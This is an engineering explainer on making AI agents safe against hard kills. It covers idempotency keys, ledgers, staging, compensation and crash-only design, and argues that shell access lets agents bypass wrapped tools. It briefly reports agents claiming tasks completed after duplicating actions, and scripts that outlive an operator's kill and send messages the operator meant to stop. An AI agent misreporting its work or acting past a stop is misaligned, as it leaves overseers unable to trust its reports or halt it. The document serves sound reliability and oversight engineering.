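# Why crash-safe tool wrappers fail for AI agents that can run arbitrary code

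## What a hard kill does and what crash-safe tools promise

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as editing files, sending messages, booking flights or changing records in a company's database. Its runs often end early because a machine crashes, a time limit expires, or an operator sees something alarming and shuts the agent down. If the agent was partway through a task, it may leave the task half done, for example with a payment made but no order placed.

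Engineers can guard against this by putting the agent's tools in crash-safe wrappers, code that makes each tool call safe to interrupt, repeat or undo. The techniques are decades old and come mostly from databases, and several research groups published versions for AI agents in 2026. The wrappers protect changes made through the wrapped tools, but many agents can also write and run programs that may change things without calling those tools. Engineers disagree about whether the wrappers can still guarantee crash safety for such agents, or whether the guarantee has to come from the environment around the agent or from limits on what its code may touch.

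### The agent loop and the moment of the kill

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works, and agents generally share the same basic cycle. A program called the harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. The harness executes any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a message and no further tool call. A single user instruction can set off hundreds of tool calls.

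A hard kill stops a process immediately from outside, without letting it finish its work or clean up. Linux systems usually do this with a signal called SIGKILL, which a process cannot catch, block or ignore, according to the Linux man page *signal(7)*. Most systems first ask the process to stop, which gives it time to clean up. Kubernetes, a common system for running software in isolated packages called containers, sends this request and waits 30 seconds by default before sending SIGKILL (Raveendran, 2024).

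The damage depends on when in the loop the kill happens. A kill while the model is still producing text does little damage. The text is lost, but no tool has acted on it, and a new harness can query the model again, though the model may propose something different the second time.

A kill during a tool call is much worse. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that updates a support ticket and never receives the reply. The process may have died after recording its intention but before sending the request, while the request was on its way, or after the ticket changed but before the harness recorded the change. On restart, these cases can look alike. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) points out that the effect either happened or did not; only the harness's information is incomplete. The harm comes from acting on a guess.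 Suppose the call was a payment. If the harness repeats it, the company may pay the invoice twice. If the harness assumes success, the order may close with the invoice unpaid. If it issues a refund to be safe, it may return money that nobody took. In databases, the standard solution is for the participants in a doubtful transaction to run a recovery protocol that determines the outcome. A tool that belongs to another company runs no such protocol, so the doubt remains until that tool offers a way to resolve it, such as a page where the harness can look up the payment's status.

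A hard kill can also land between two calls, when every individual action is complete but the task is not. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a holiday-booking agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. If the agent is killed after reserving the hotel, the traveller has a flight and a room but no car or email. No tool has failed, so a wrapper that looks at one call at a time has nothing to repair.

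### Kill-safe is more than stoppable

*Kill-Safe Synchronization Abstractions* (Flatt and Findler, 2004) applied the term "kill-safe" to threads, the parallel strands of work inside one program. If two threads share a queue and one is terminated while inserting an item, the queue may end up corrupt or frozen for the other. Operations on a kill-safe queue appear all-or-nothing even when a thread is terminated. At the time, programmers could get this guarantee only for structures built into the language's run-time system, which could delay a termination until the queue was in order. Flatt and Findler extended the guarantee to structures that programmers write themselves. In their design, a separate manager thread maintains the queue. Terminating a thread that uses the queue only suspends the manager, and a surviving thread can resume it. The design still relies on primitives supplied by the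 run-time system.

For agents, the definition must cover more than one program's memory. An agent and its surroundings are kill-safe if a hard kill at any moment leaves them in an acceptable state, or in one from which recovery reliably reaches an acceptable state. This must hold even during a call, so a system that survives a kill between calls but corrupts a file when killed during one is not kill-safe.

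Being stoppable is a far weaker property than being crash-safe. SIGKILL will stop almost any program, but Herb Sutter regarded that as a trap in his Dr. Dobb's column *Interrupt Politely*. A thread killed while moving money may have debited one account and not yet credited the other. It may also hold a lock, which keeps other threads away from data that is being changed. If the system releases the lock, the other threads see corrupt data; if it doesn't, they wait forever, which Sutter thought was usually the better outcome. He recommended asking a thread to stop and letting it do so at well-defined points. He allowed a kill only in rare cases, when the thread does nothing but read memory and owns no resources, or when the operator means to restart the whole process or machine without any cleanup.

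His advice is sound for code that cooperates. But a power failure gives code no chance to clean up, and an operator who shuts down an agent because it is misbehaving has little reason to rely on the agent's own cleanup. In those situations the hard kill is the stop that works, and the engineer has to prepare for its consequences. Even then, kill-safety covers only unfinished operations and can't undo an unwise email sent an hour before the kill.

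### Four devices

Wrappers draw on idempotent operations, ledgers, staging and compensation. An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but adding a comment is not, because each repeat adds another comment. A wrapper can often make such an operation idempotent by attaching a key to the request, so that the receiving service recognises a repeat and does not act on it again. Xu's test system computes the key from the action's identifier and its content. *Agent libOS* (2026) traces the same idea to RIFL, a protocol that uses stable request identities and durable records of completion to suppress duplicate remote calls. The key does not help if the receiving service ignores it. In Xu's experiments, a repeated create-or-update request could leave a ticket with the same final value while the target's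 records showed two operations. That is harmless unless each operation triggers something else, such as a notification to the customer.

A ledger is a durable record of each intended action and its known outcome, which the harness writes before acting and reads during recovery. If the ledger holds "pay invoice 42: started" and no matching "done", a restarted harness can identify the one payment it has to check. This check, called reconciliation, queries the target to find out whether the effect took place. The result may be yes, no or unknown, and Xu's system leaves unknown cases open instead of assuming an outcome. An idempotency key prevents a repeated request from paying the invoice twice, but with the key alone, the harness may still have no way to establish after a crash whether the invoice was paid at all. Xu's fault-injection tests support this distinction between the ledger and the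 key.

Staging keeps changes apart from the real state until someone or something accepts them, and the commit makes them real. For example, an agent may edit a copy of a folder, which replaces the original only at the end. Messages can be staged too. In the booking example, Mohammadi and colleagues hold the confirmation email inside the wrapper, tell the agent that it is queued, and send it only on commit. *Cordon* (2026) extends the scheme to a whole task. It collects local changes and outgoing effects, checks them together against the task's constraints, and then releases them or aborts. A kill before the commit loses only the staged work. A kill during the commit is harder to handle because a commit may consist of several actions. If it must send two irreversible requests to two different companies, one may go through and the other fail, and Mohammadi and colleagues concede that no layer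 above the tools can make the pair all-or-nothing.

Compensation is a later action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it, such as a refund. The classic form is the saga, a long transaction split into steps, each with its own offsetting action. When the flight fails in the booking example, the wrapper cancels the other reservations in reverse order of dependency, and the hotel may keep a fee. Some actions have no adequate offset. Cancelling a non-refundable ticket does not recover the money. Trofimov and Novikov describe a supplier who acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it. The withdrawal succeeds, but the supplier is still bound by its own commitments. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) uses a log of the agent's actions to choose how to offset them, on the ground that developers cannot depend on a language model to reverse its own failed operations.

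A tool can have one of these properties and lack the others. Deleting a file is idempotent, but nobody can undo it without a backup. A bank transfer may accept an idempotency key but offer no way to hold the money until commit. The wrapper's author has to know which techniques work for each tool, and a wrong classification can do as much damage as having no wrapper.

### Crash-only software

The devices above protect single actions or groups of them. *Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) deals with whole systems and proposes abolishing the clean shutdown, so that crashing becomes the normal way to stop. Candea and Fox reasoned that nobody can build a system that never crashes, so software has to survive crashes anyway. Once it does, a clean shutdown is extra code that can contain extra bugs. People keep it mainly to make normal operation faster. For example, a file system that holds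 updates in memory avoids slow writes to disk but needs a long repair after a crash. A clean shutdown may not even save time when rebooting. In what Candea and Fox called a casual comparison, a Red Hat 8 machine took 104 seconds to reboot with a clean shutdown and 75 seconds with a crash, while Windows XP took 61 and 48 seconds, and no important data was lost.

In this design, the only way to stop a component is to crash it, and every start runs its recovery code. Each component has a single power-off switch outside it, such as the command `kill -9`, which sends SIGKILL, or the power switch on the physical or virtual machine. The switch works even when the component's code is broken because it runs none of that code. Since recovery code runs at every start, engineers have a fair chance of finding its faults before an emergency.

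Candea and Fox list the properties that they deem sufficient for such a system, while allowing that some systems may not need all of them:

- All important lasting state lives in dedicated stores, such as databases, and the stores are themselves crash-only. Otherwise the problem has only moved down a level.
- Something outside each component, such as an operating system or a virtual machine, enforces the boundary around it.
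- Every interaction has a timeout. A caller that receives no answer in time treats the other side as failed and reports it.
- Every resource comes on a lease, a grant that expires unless its holder renews it, so a dead component cannot tie up storage or processor time indefinitely.
- Every request carries the context needed to process it, a flag for whether it is idempotent, and a time-to-live, which limits how long anyone may go on retrying it.

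The conditions depend on one another. When a component dies while handling a request, the caller's timeout expires, and a recovery program crashes the component again to make sure it is off, then restarts it. The second crash is harmless because it has no further effect on a component that is already off. The caller then checks the request's idempotency flag and time-to-live and, if both permit, resends the request. The new component can process it because the request carries its own context and the persistent state is in the store. If the request is not idempotent, the system has to roll it back, compensate for it or tolerate the inconsistency. A prototype that restarted components of a Java application server in this way completed 78% more client requests under injected faults than a version without crash-only restarts.

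Candea and Fox designed their proposal for Internet services that handle large numbers of relatively short tasks. Each service runs as a single installation inside one data center and one administrative domain, so one organisation controls every part. Most requests have to be idempotent, and the design does not by itself handle components that keep running but return wrong results. Candea and Fox expected many other kinds of application to be impractical or infeasible to build this way. An agent that books a trip with three companies works across several administrative domains, so it does not meet the single-domain condition.

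Parts of the design have nonetheless reached AI agents. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* notes that harnesses often run in the same container as the files they work on, so the run dies if the container does. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that separates the harness from the container. A log of the session's events is stored outside the harness, and if the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. If the container dies, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, which may retry in a new container. The harness and its log resemble Candea and Fox's stateless component with its separate store. This design makes the session recoverable, but it doesn't make the agent kill-safe, because a script in the dead container may have sent half its updates to an outside service, and the log will hold only the call and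 the error. If the model runs the script again, the service may receive that half twice.

A wrapper could have caught those updates if they had passed through one. Mohammadi and colleagues say their guarantees assume that every call with an effect goes through their adapters. But one of the standard tools in Codex is a shell, which starts new processes on the user's machine from whatever command the model writes. Bolin adds that Codex's sandbox, its set of restrictions on files and network access, applies only to that shell, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails. An agent may therefore have both a shell and a payment tool with a ledger, a key and a refund procedure. Given network access and a password, a ten-line script run from the shell can reach the same payment service without using the ledger, the key or the refund procedure.

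## First view: make every tool safe to interrupt

An engineer can accept that a script might bypass the payment tool and still want the guarantee in the tool. Before a tool call runs, the harness has the tool's name, the arguments and the destination. An operating system or network gateway below the harness handles file writes and web requests, and may have no way to distinguish a payment from a request for a balance. Much of what an agent changes also belongs to other companies. Restoring a snapshot of the agent's own machine does not return a payment, so the harness needs the payment service's cooperation to find out what happened and avoid paying again. Engineers can write the code for this into the tool and test it beforehand, and it then covers every call to the tool, even when the model is careless.

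### One payment, step by step

Suppose the agent has to pay invoice 42. The protocol combines the ledger, the idempotency key and reconciliation in a fixed order:

1. The harness assigns the payment an operation identifier, a label that stays the same for every attempt at this payment.
2. It writes the identifier and the intended payment to the ledger.
3. It sends the request, with a key derived from the identifier.
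4. The payment service compares the key with those it has already stored. If the key is new, the service pays and stores the key with the result. If the key is old, it returns the stored result and pays nothing.
5. The harness writes the outcome to the ledger.
6. After a kill, a new harness reads the ledger and queries the service about every entry that has no outcome.

| Kill lands | Ledger | Payment service | Recovery |
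|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 | Empty | No payment | Nothing to repair; the model can propose the payment again |
| Between 2 and 3 | Intent only | No payment | Finds no payment and sends the request |
| Between 3 and 4 | Intent only | No payment yet; the request is on its way | Finds no payment and sends the request again with the same key; the service pays for whichever copy arrives first |
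| Between 4 and 5 | Intent only | One payment | Finds the payment and writes the outcome |
| After 5 | Intent and outcome | One payment | Passes the stored outcome to the model |

The ledger looks the same in the three middle rows, so the harness has to query the service. The harness must write to the ledger before it pays. If it paid first, a kill before the write would leave a payment with no trace in the ledger, and recovery would not look for it. The service has to store the key and the payment together. If it stored the key and then crashed before paying, it would reject every later attempt to pay an invoice that was still open. A second kill during recovery does no harm, because recovery consists of queries, ledger entries and requests with the old key, all of which a new harness can repeat.

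Xu splits the second step in two. The runtime first reserves the action in its ledger, then marks it as in flight just before sending the request. If an entry is reserved but not marked as in flight, the request was never sent.

### Tests with injected faults

Xu collected 96 responses from two language models on 24 constructed cases and replayed the actions they proposed through several versions of a runtime to measure what each part of the protocol contributes. The actions went to a small database that could add an alert, create or update a ticket, or change a case's status if the case still had the expected old status. A database-side record, separate from the runtime's ledger, counted the effects that actually occurred. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. On each system, 4,000 trials ran without faults for comparison. Xu introduced faults in the rest by killing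 processes at set points, repeating requests, suppressing replies or making disk writes fail.

The full runtime never repeated an effect in 200 matched trials, each of which involved a repeated request or a crash just after the effect. Three simpler versions each repeated effects in 117 of those trials. One of them kept a durable log but neither reserved actions nor suppressed repeats, and it did no better than the other two, which had no log.

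Xu also tested the runtime without the ledger's reservations, in-flight marks, completion records and check for repeats. The database still rejected duplicates by their keys, and no effect occurred twice in 300 trials. But in 170 of 170 trials the effect was an orphan, meaning that it existed in the database but the ledger had no final record of it. The full runtime left no orphans. Part of this difference follows from the definition of an orphan, because the reduced runtime writes no completion records. The recovery figures are better evidence. The full runtime reached the correct end state without an operator's help in 300 of 300 trials, and the reduced one did so in 200.

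With only reconciliation removed, there were again no duplicates, but in all 100 known crashes after the effect, the runtime could not determine whether the action had happened. With reconciliation, it could every time.

In a later set of trials, the database made the change, but its reply came late or never arrived. The simpler versions each repeated effects in 66 of 100 trials, while the full runtime never did. The other 34 trials were all status changes, which the database rejected the second time because the case had already left the expected status. A condition like this protects an action even if the service accepts no keys.

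Protection cut the runtime's speed to about one-seventh of the simplest version's, from 319 to 42 operations a second on Linux and from 21 to 3 on Windows. The median delay on Windows grew by about 91 milliseconds per action, which is small for an agent that waits seconds for each model response. A failing disk caused more trouble, because the full runtime does not mark an action complete until it has saved evidence of the result. When Xu made those writes fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. The runtime saves the evidence after sending the request, so an unresolved action may well have taken effect.

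These results come from one runtime on a single host, and Xu built both the runtime and the database, which always honours the key. Xu tested crashes by killing processes, not by cutting the power. Because the trials reuse the same few cases, hundreds of trials are not hundreds of independent tests. For example, when Xu counted the late and missing replies by case, the full runtime did better than the simplest version in eight of twelve cases and tied in the other four, which gives a p-value of about 0.10 after correction for multiple comparisons. The study is a preprint without peer review, and Xu has not deposited the code or full records with it. Even so, the failures appeared where the protocol's logic predicts them, in the versions that lacked the relevant part. The study is much weaker evidence about how often a deployed agent would recover.

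### Requests that arrive late

None of Xu's faults reproduces the middle row of the table, where the request is still in transit when recovery queries the service. The service correctly reports no payment, the harness pays again, and then the first request arrives. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this case with nine recent models and six simulated services, including billing, email and deployment. "Exactly once" means that a required action takes effect without being missed or repeated. Li interrupted requests and left the agents running, but this creates the same uncertainty about the request as a kill does.

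Over 25,930 episodes, the rate of duplicate actions depended on whether a query could show what had happened to the original request. The six strongest models usually checked before retrying. When the action had succeeded but the confirmation was lost, they duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes. When the original request was still in flight, they duplicated it in 56%. When the network delivered one request twice, the figure was 74%, and the models had received no error that might have prompted a check.

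Li also proved that checking alone can't solve the problem of late requests. Suppose that a request without a key times out at time t. In one scenario it never takes effect, and in another it takes effect after a delay d. To guarantee that the task finishes within time T in the first scenario, a recovery procedure has to resend the request by t + T. If the service's records lag behind its actions by L, and d is greater than T + L, every query before the resend returns the same answer in both scenarios. The procedure therefore resends in the second scenario too, and the action happens twice.

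Waiting helps if the harness has an upper limit on the delay. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a wrapper that waited 120 seconds before checking achieved exactly-once results in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour achieved 84%, and the average episode took about 50 simulated minutes. A wrapper that automatically attached idempotency keys achieved 94% in a minute and a half.

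In the most useful experiment for the first view, Li changed only the services, making every write that was not already idempotent accept a key. The key was optional, but the models attached one in 98% of the episodes with faults, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. A wrapper of under two hundred lines that attached the keys itself raised exactly-once success to 99%. In a further test with one model, the combination worked unchanged in a minimal harness and three production harnesses. This is good evidence for putting the protection in the tool and the service behind it, where it doesn't depend on the operator's choice of model or harness.

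A wrapper without that support from the service can make matters worse. When Li added automatic retries, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%, because the wrapper repeated actions before any sign of a problem reached the model. Another wrapper included a notice that it would verify an action before letting the model repeat it. With that notice, one strong model referred late requests to a human in 3% of episodes instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate on such requests rose from 50% to 71%. The operator might not have noticed the duplicates, because across the main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something.

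In Li's standard setting, two of eleven kinds of non-idempotent write accepted keys, and Li thought the share was lower in many real services. A company that owns its tools can build in support for keys. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a commercial system with 85 tools. Under its design, tools that write enforce idempotency through keys supplied by the caller, and a verification step then reads back the changed state.

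### From one call to a whole task

Even when each call is protected, a task can stop partway and leave a traveller with a flight and a room but no car. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed an early runtime that lets a person review an agent's actions afterwards, undo those that can be undone, and limit the possible damage from the rest. They also wanted users to be able to require that a task either finish completely or have no effect. SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) is designed for plans that several agents carry out together, and Li groups it with systems that provide transactions or compensation.

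Atomix then added a rule for when a group of effects may become final. With a 30% chance of a fault at each call, it completed 17 of 30 customer-service tasks (57%) cleanly, while most of the alternatives completed between 0% and 7%. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying from it completed 16 of 30. Atomix had a clearer advantage with emails, which cannot be recalled once sent. It held back all 500 that should not go out and released all 500 valid ones. Mohammadi and colleagues do not claim full crash-safe exactly-once execution, and they have checked their protection against duplicates after a crash only with unit tests, which test small pieces of code separately.

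*Cordon* has the most explicit rules for a crash in the middle of a task. It stages the whole task as one transaction, with file changes in a shadow copy that the agent can read as though they were real, and messages in an outbox. Just before the commit, the runtime writes a manifest that lists the staged changes and the pending messages. Recovery then depends on how far the transaction had got:

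- If the transaction was ready but no command had left a record of running, recovery aborts it.
- If commands were partway through, a person has to review the transaction, because the runtime cannot prove how far they got.
- If the runtime was validating the changes, it validates them again.
- If the manifest existed but the commit was unfinished, recovery compares the files with the manifest. It completes the commit if they agree and rolls back if they don't.
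- If a message had already left the outbox, the runtime resends it only with evidence from its idempotency record that the first dispatch did not complete. Otherwise it marks the message for audit or compensation.

The last rule is the same protocol used for a single call, and it also depends on the receiving end supporting a key or a status query.

*Cordon* reports fast, complete rollback for local files. In 15 trials across five scripted failures, the median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds and left no differences in the files, and the agent's task could always continue. Two ordinary ways of restoring files with Git, the version-control program, left a median of 73 differences, and the task could not continue in any trial. A more thorough Git cleanup allowed the task to continue in 12 of 15 trials but did not restore changed file permissions. Each scripted failure began with a bad step by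 the agent rather than a kill, so the results support the undo mechanism but don't test the rules for an interrupted commit.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) uses smaller units. In each one, a data-analysis agent explores the data, runs some code and validates the result. It then either commits the unit to a workspace that keeps old versions, or discards it and tries again, up to twice. On 104 data-analysis tasks, this agent scored 74.6%, against 64.0% for the commercial agent Claude Code with the same underlying model. When Sun and colleagues let failed attempts into the workspace and the agent's memory, the score in one subject area fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. Discarding unfinished work thus seems to help the agent's later reasoning as well as protect the files. Sun and colleagues did not kill the agent in their tests. They envisage idempotency keys, action logs and automatic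 compensation for a library of reusable skills, but did not test these against crashes.

With small transactions, a kill loses little work but can leave the task half done between two commits. Putting the whole task in one transaction avoids that state, but it puts more unfinished work at risk and makes messages wait longer.

### A restarted model may write a different request

The protocol depends on the second attempt carrying the same identifier as the first. A conventional program that restarts from a saved state can generally send the same request again, but a language model may write a different one. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even with the model's randomness setting at zero, rounding differences in the hardware can change its text. If the model makes up the reference number for a payment, it may make up a different one after a restart, and the bank's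 check for duplicates then finds no match.

In a small experiment with a simulated bank, Zheng and colleagues restored an agent to a checkpoint from before a transfer. All ten restored runs made the transfer twice, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. They warn that someone able to cause a crash could exploit this. A restored agent may also regain a single-use approval that it has already used. A service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every attempt to reuse one, so here too the effective check was at the target.

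The same researchers surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found that none enforced exactly-once execution at the tool boundary. Users had reported tools that ran again when a workflow resumed, duplicate emails and repeated charges. The survey draws on bug reports, forum posts and documentation, so it shows that such failures occur in widely used software but not how often. Some entries have little to do with restarts, such as one about an undo function that reverted the work of unrelated agents.

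Xu's experiment avoided this difficulty by replaying stored responses, so the second request always matched the first. Xu's key depends partly on the request's content, so a model that reworded a ticket comment after a restart would change the key even if the harness kept the old identifier.

Models do reuse keys when the earlier request is still in their context. Among the late requests that agents resent in Li's experiments, 432 carried the original key, and none of these caused a duplicate. In 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those led to duplicates. The model changed the key in only two cases, and both led to duplicates. Li's agents kept their conversation throughout, whereas the restore in Zheng's experiment had removed the transfer from the agent's memory. That difference probably explains much of the gap between the two results, although ten trials with one model are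 too few to give a reliable rate.

A harness with a ledger can avoid part of the problem by settling every open entry before it queries the model again and including the outcomes in the prompt. The model then has less reason to propose the payment again. Li suggests that the harness should also fix one key for each intended action and replace any new key the model supplies. But the harness then has to decide whether two requests are for the same intended action. Two requests to pay the same person $500 may be one payment and a retry, or two payments that the user wants. Zheng and colleagues propose that a second language model compare the new request with the logged one. If only details such as the reference number have changed, the wrapper returns the old result. If the recipient or amount has changed, the wrapper blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task.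 They have neither built nor tested this, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or be deliberately deceived.

### What happens to shell commands

A harness could treat a shell like any other tool and give each command an identifier and a ledger entry. The entry would record that the command had started, but it would not make the command safe to repeat, because a single command can run a script that takes twenty actions at several services, and no single service can report which of the twenty happened. In Atomix, the code around a tool has to declare which resources a call may touch. A declaration that is too broad makes other work wait unnecessarily, and one that is too narrow lets conflicting changes go undetected. For an arbitrary command, the only safe declaration covers everything the command can reach. Mohammadi and colleagues leave confining processes to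 other systems, which they expect operators to use alongside theirs.

The designs that do run code rely on safeguards outside the tool. Patil and colleagues execute generated code in a container or virtual machine, with only the files, network access and credentials it needs. Sun and colleagues' agent normally works by writing and running code. Their versioned workspace can exclude a failed unit's files, but it can't take back a request the code has sent to an outside service.

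*Cordon* goes furthest. It runs each command in a sandbox on a copy of the workspace, stages any file changes and blocks network access by default. If a tool declares that it needs the network, its traffic goes through a proxy that permits only listed hosts and records outgoing data. A permitted request can therefore take effect before the transaction commits. The guarantees cover only operations that the runtime can observe and control. *Cordon* rejects tools that cannot declare their effects, or records them as boundary violations.

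Neither fault study allowed agents to use a shell. Xu's runtime could perform only the three database operations. Li gave the minimal harness a fixed set of service tools and told agents in the production harnesses not to write code or use a shell, files or the web. Li also restricted the production harnesses to the approved tools where their settings allowed it. Where they did not, only the instruction limited agents to those tools.

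## Second view: code execution voids the promise, so the environment must keep it

Many deployed coding agents have a shell, and for some engineers this settles where the guarantee has to sit. Their argument is short:

1. A wrapper's guarantee covers only the calls that go through the wrapper.
2. An agent with general code execution, which means a shell or interpreter that runs programs of its own choosing, can produce the same effects without such a call.
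3. A hard kill can land while those effects are under way.
4. So an agent whose tools are all crash-safe may still not be kill-safe.

Mohammadi and colleagues grant the first premise. The third follows from the definition of a hard kill, which can come at any moment. The second depends on how the operator has set up the agent. A shell without network access or passwords can't pay an invoice, but it can still leave a folder of files half rewritten. Kill-safety must hold at every moment, so one unprotected effect that recovery can't repair defeats it.

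The argument applies even if the agent isn't trying to evade anything. An agent that has to rename a function in 300 files needs at least 300 calls with an editing tool, but can do it in a second with one line of shell. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a system that screens agents' tool calls, similarly assumes an agent that is not adversarial by design, yet expects unsafe commands from it because of over-eager planning, invented file paths or ambiguous instructions. How often agents bypass their tools in practice is a separate, empirical question.

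The four steps show only that wrappers are not enough. To conclude that the environment must keep the promise, engineers also need the claim that every effect has to cross the environment's boundary. *ClawLess* (2026), a security design for agents, makes this claim about the operating system. However autonomous an agent is, its programs rely on system calls (requests to the operating system) to open files, use the network and start processes. A script may bypass the payment tool, but it can't send anything over the network without a system call.

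### A shell measured against crash-only design

An ordinary shell fails most of Candea and Fox's conditions for crash-only software. Important lasting state is supposed to stay in dedicated stores, but a shell command can write to any file its user account may change. Scripts leave partial downloads, lock files and progress notes wherever the model puts them. The shell session also holds its current folder and variables in memory, so killing it erases them.

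Shell commands also lack information that crash-only requests must include. The command `python migrate.py` has no context, idempotency flag or time limit for retries. Its effect depends on the script's contents, the folder it starts in and the data there, so the harness can't determine from the command whether a second run would be harmless.

Leases fail by default because a process started from a shell keeps its memory and network connections until it ends. If a script rents a machine from a cloud provider, the charges continue until someone shuts it down.

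After a timeout, a harness can stop waiting for a slow command, but it also has to make sure the command has stopped running, and agent software sometimes omits that step. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested the stop controls of agent frameworks and found effects that completed after the framework had reported a timeout.

That leaves the externally enforced boundary, which an operator can supply by running the shell in a container or virtual machine. Candea and Fox list virtual machines and ordinary operating-system processes among the ways to enforce such a boundary. They note that others have argued for virtual machines because they are small and simple compared with the programs inside them. The same layer can impose timeouts and leases by destroying the machine when its time runs out. It can't make commands self-describing, so it doesn't settle whether to run `migrate.py` again.

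### One migration, done twice

To see what this means for recovery, suppose a company asks an agent to move 1,000 customer records to a new database table, switch its application to that table and email the customers about the change. The application runs on two servers, and nobody edits a record until the switch begins.

With only wrapped tools, the agent makes 2,001 calls. A thousand calls each copy one record, using the customer number as the key, so a repeated call overwrites the same row. One call changes the shared setting from which both servers read the table name. The other thousand each send one email, with a key that the mail service uses to avoid sending duplicates. The harness records every call in the ledger before the call starts.

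At four seconds per call, including the model's turn, the job takes more than two hours. The agent may instead write a thirty-line script, start it in the background from the shell and finish in a few minutes. The script copies the records in a loop, edits a configuration file on each server and sends the emails in a second loop. After every 50 emails, it saves its progress in a temporary file. The ledger has one entry, for the shell command that started the script. Because a background command returns at once, the harness has already marked that entry as done.

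If the operator kills only the harness, the script may keep running. If the operator destroys the whole container, the script stops too.

| Kill lands | Wrapped tools only | Script stops with the agent | Script keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 600 records | The ledger lists 600 copies. The new harness checks any open entry and copies the rest. | The new table holds 600 rows that are missing from the ledger. A second run may insert them again. | A new agent may start a second copy alongside the first. The old script later switches the application and sends the emails. |
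| During the switch | The setting names either the old table or the new one. The new harness reads it and finishes. | One server uses the new table and the other the old one. Customers' edits go to different tables. | The second server switches a moment later and 1,000 emails follow, even if the operator stopped the agent because the copied records were wrong. |
| After 420 emails | The ledger lists 420 emails. The new harness checks any open entry with the mail service and sends the other 580. | The progress file stops at 400. A script that resumes from there sends 20 customers a second email. | The other 580 emails go out after the kill, and a new agent may send some of them again. |

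If the script had copied all the records in a single database transaction, the database would have discarded an unfinished copy, and the case in the first row of the table would be safe as long as the script stopped too. But the safety of the migration would then depend on untested code that the model had written a minute earlier. An engineer could also have built an equally fast wrapped tool for migrations, but only by foreseeing that the agent would need one.

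### Five failures

The script can fail in five different ways:

- Effects are missing from the ledger. Recovery starts from open entries, and here it finds none, so the new harness treats the migration as finished when the table holds 600 of the 1,000 records.
- Processes survive the kill. On Linux, killing a process does not by default kill the processes that it started. Even harmless commands can outlast an agent's work. During tests described in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026), one agent ran the text-processing program `awk` without naming a file, and the command waited for input that never came. Commands of this kind kept two agents alive for 941 and 1,461 seconds after they had given their replies.
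- A change with several steps stops in the middle, as when only one of the two servers has switched. Each file is intact, and the combination is wrong.
- The information needed for recovery lies in files that nobody tracks. The script's progress file is in a temporary folder. A new agent may not know that it exists, and a restart may delete it.
- The agent can overwrite the ledger or a backup. A script that runs short of disk space might delete old files, among them the backup of the customer table. If the ledger is on the same disk, the script can delete that too, and then calls that did go through wrappers lose their protection as well.

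A remedy for one failure may do nothing for another, or make it worse. Zheng, Yang and colleagues note in *AgentCgroup* (2026) that Linux can kill every process in a group at once, including processes that start during the kill. That stops the surviving script, but it may stop it partway through its work, perhaps when it has finished with one server but not the other. Letting the script finish would prevent that, but then the operator couldn't stop it from sending 1,000 emails. Moving the ledger to another machine protects its existing entries but doesn't add the missing ones.

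### Most calls protected, most of the time unprotected

Wrappers can cover most of an agent's calls and still leave most of its tool execution time unprotected. For example, suppose a run makes 80 wrapped calls of 2 seconds each and 20 shell calls of 60 seconds each. The wrappers protect 80% of the calls, but the shell calls take up 1,200 of the 1,360 seconds of tool execution. A kill at a random moment of tool execution therefore has an 88% chance of landing in an unprotected call.

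More generally, if a share p of the calls is unprotected and each unprotected call lasts r times as long as a protected one, the probability is pr / (pr + 1 − p). In the illustration, p is 0.2 and r is 30. If shell calls took only ten times as long as the others, the probability would still be 71%.

Measurements of real agents show the same imbalance. Zheng and colleagues ran the coding agent Claude Code on software engineering tasks with two models. Shell commands accounted for 80.6% of tool time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 98.8% with GLM-4.7-Flash. An average shell command took 4 to 6 seconds, while the tools for reading and editing files took less than half a second.

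These shares overstate the danger for two reasons. First, tools ran for only about 20% of the agents' active time with Haiku and 35% with GLM, and the models' own processing took most of the rest. A kill at a random moment of the whole run would therefore interrupt a shell command roughly 16% of the time with Haiku and 34% with GLM. Second, software tests took up 73% of the shell time with Haiku and 45% with GLM, and an interrupted test usually leaves little to repair.

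But many systems kill a program that uses too much memory, and these kills are more likely than random ones to land in the middle of a command. With Haiku, 98.5% of the sharp rises in memory use happened during tool calls, which took up 28.5% of the sampled time. With GLM, the figures were 67.3% and 35.8%. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, traced agents on five sets of tasks and found that they mostly read and explore early on, and execute commands and write files later, so a late kill puts more at risk. Background scripts add to the time at risk but not to the measured tool-call time, because the call ends as soon as the script starts.

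### Why a wrapper around the shell does not close the gap

One possible repair is to wrap the shell itself. Before running a command, the harness would work out the command's effects, record them in the ledger and prepare a way to undo them. This works for simple commands, such as one that creates a single folder. But no procedure can work out the effects of every program. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a given kind of behaviour and others do not, no general procedure can always determine which programs have it.

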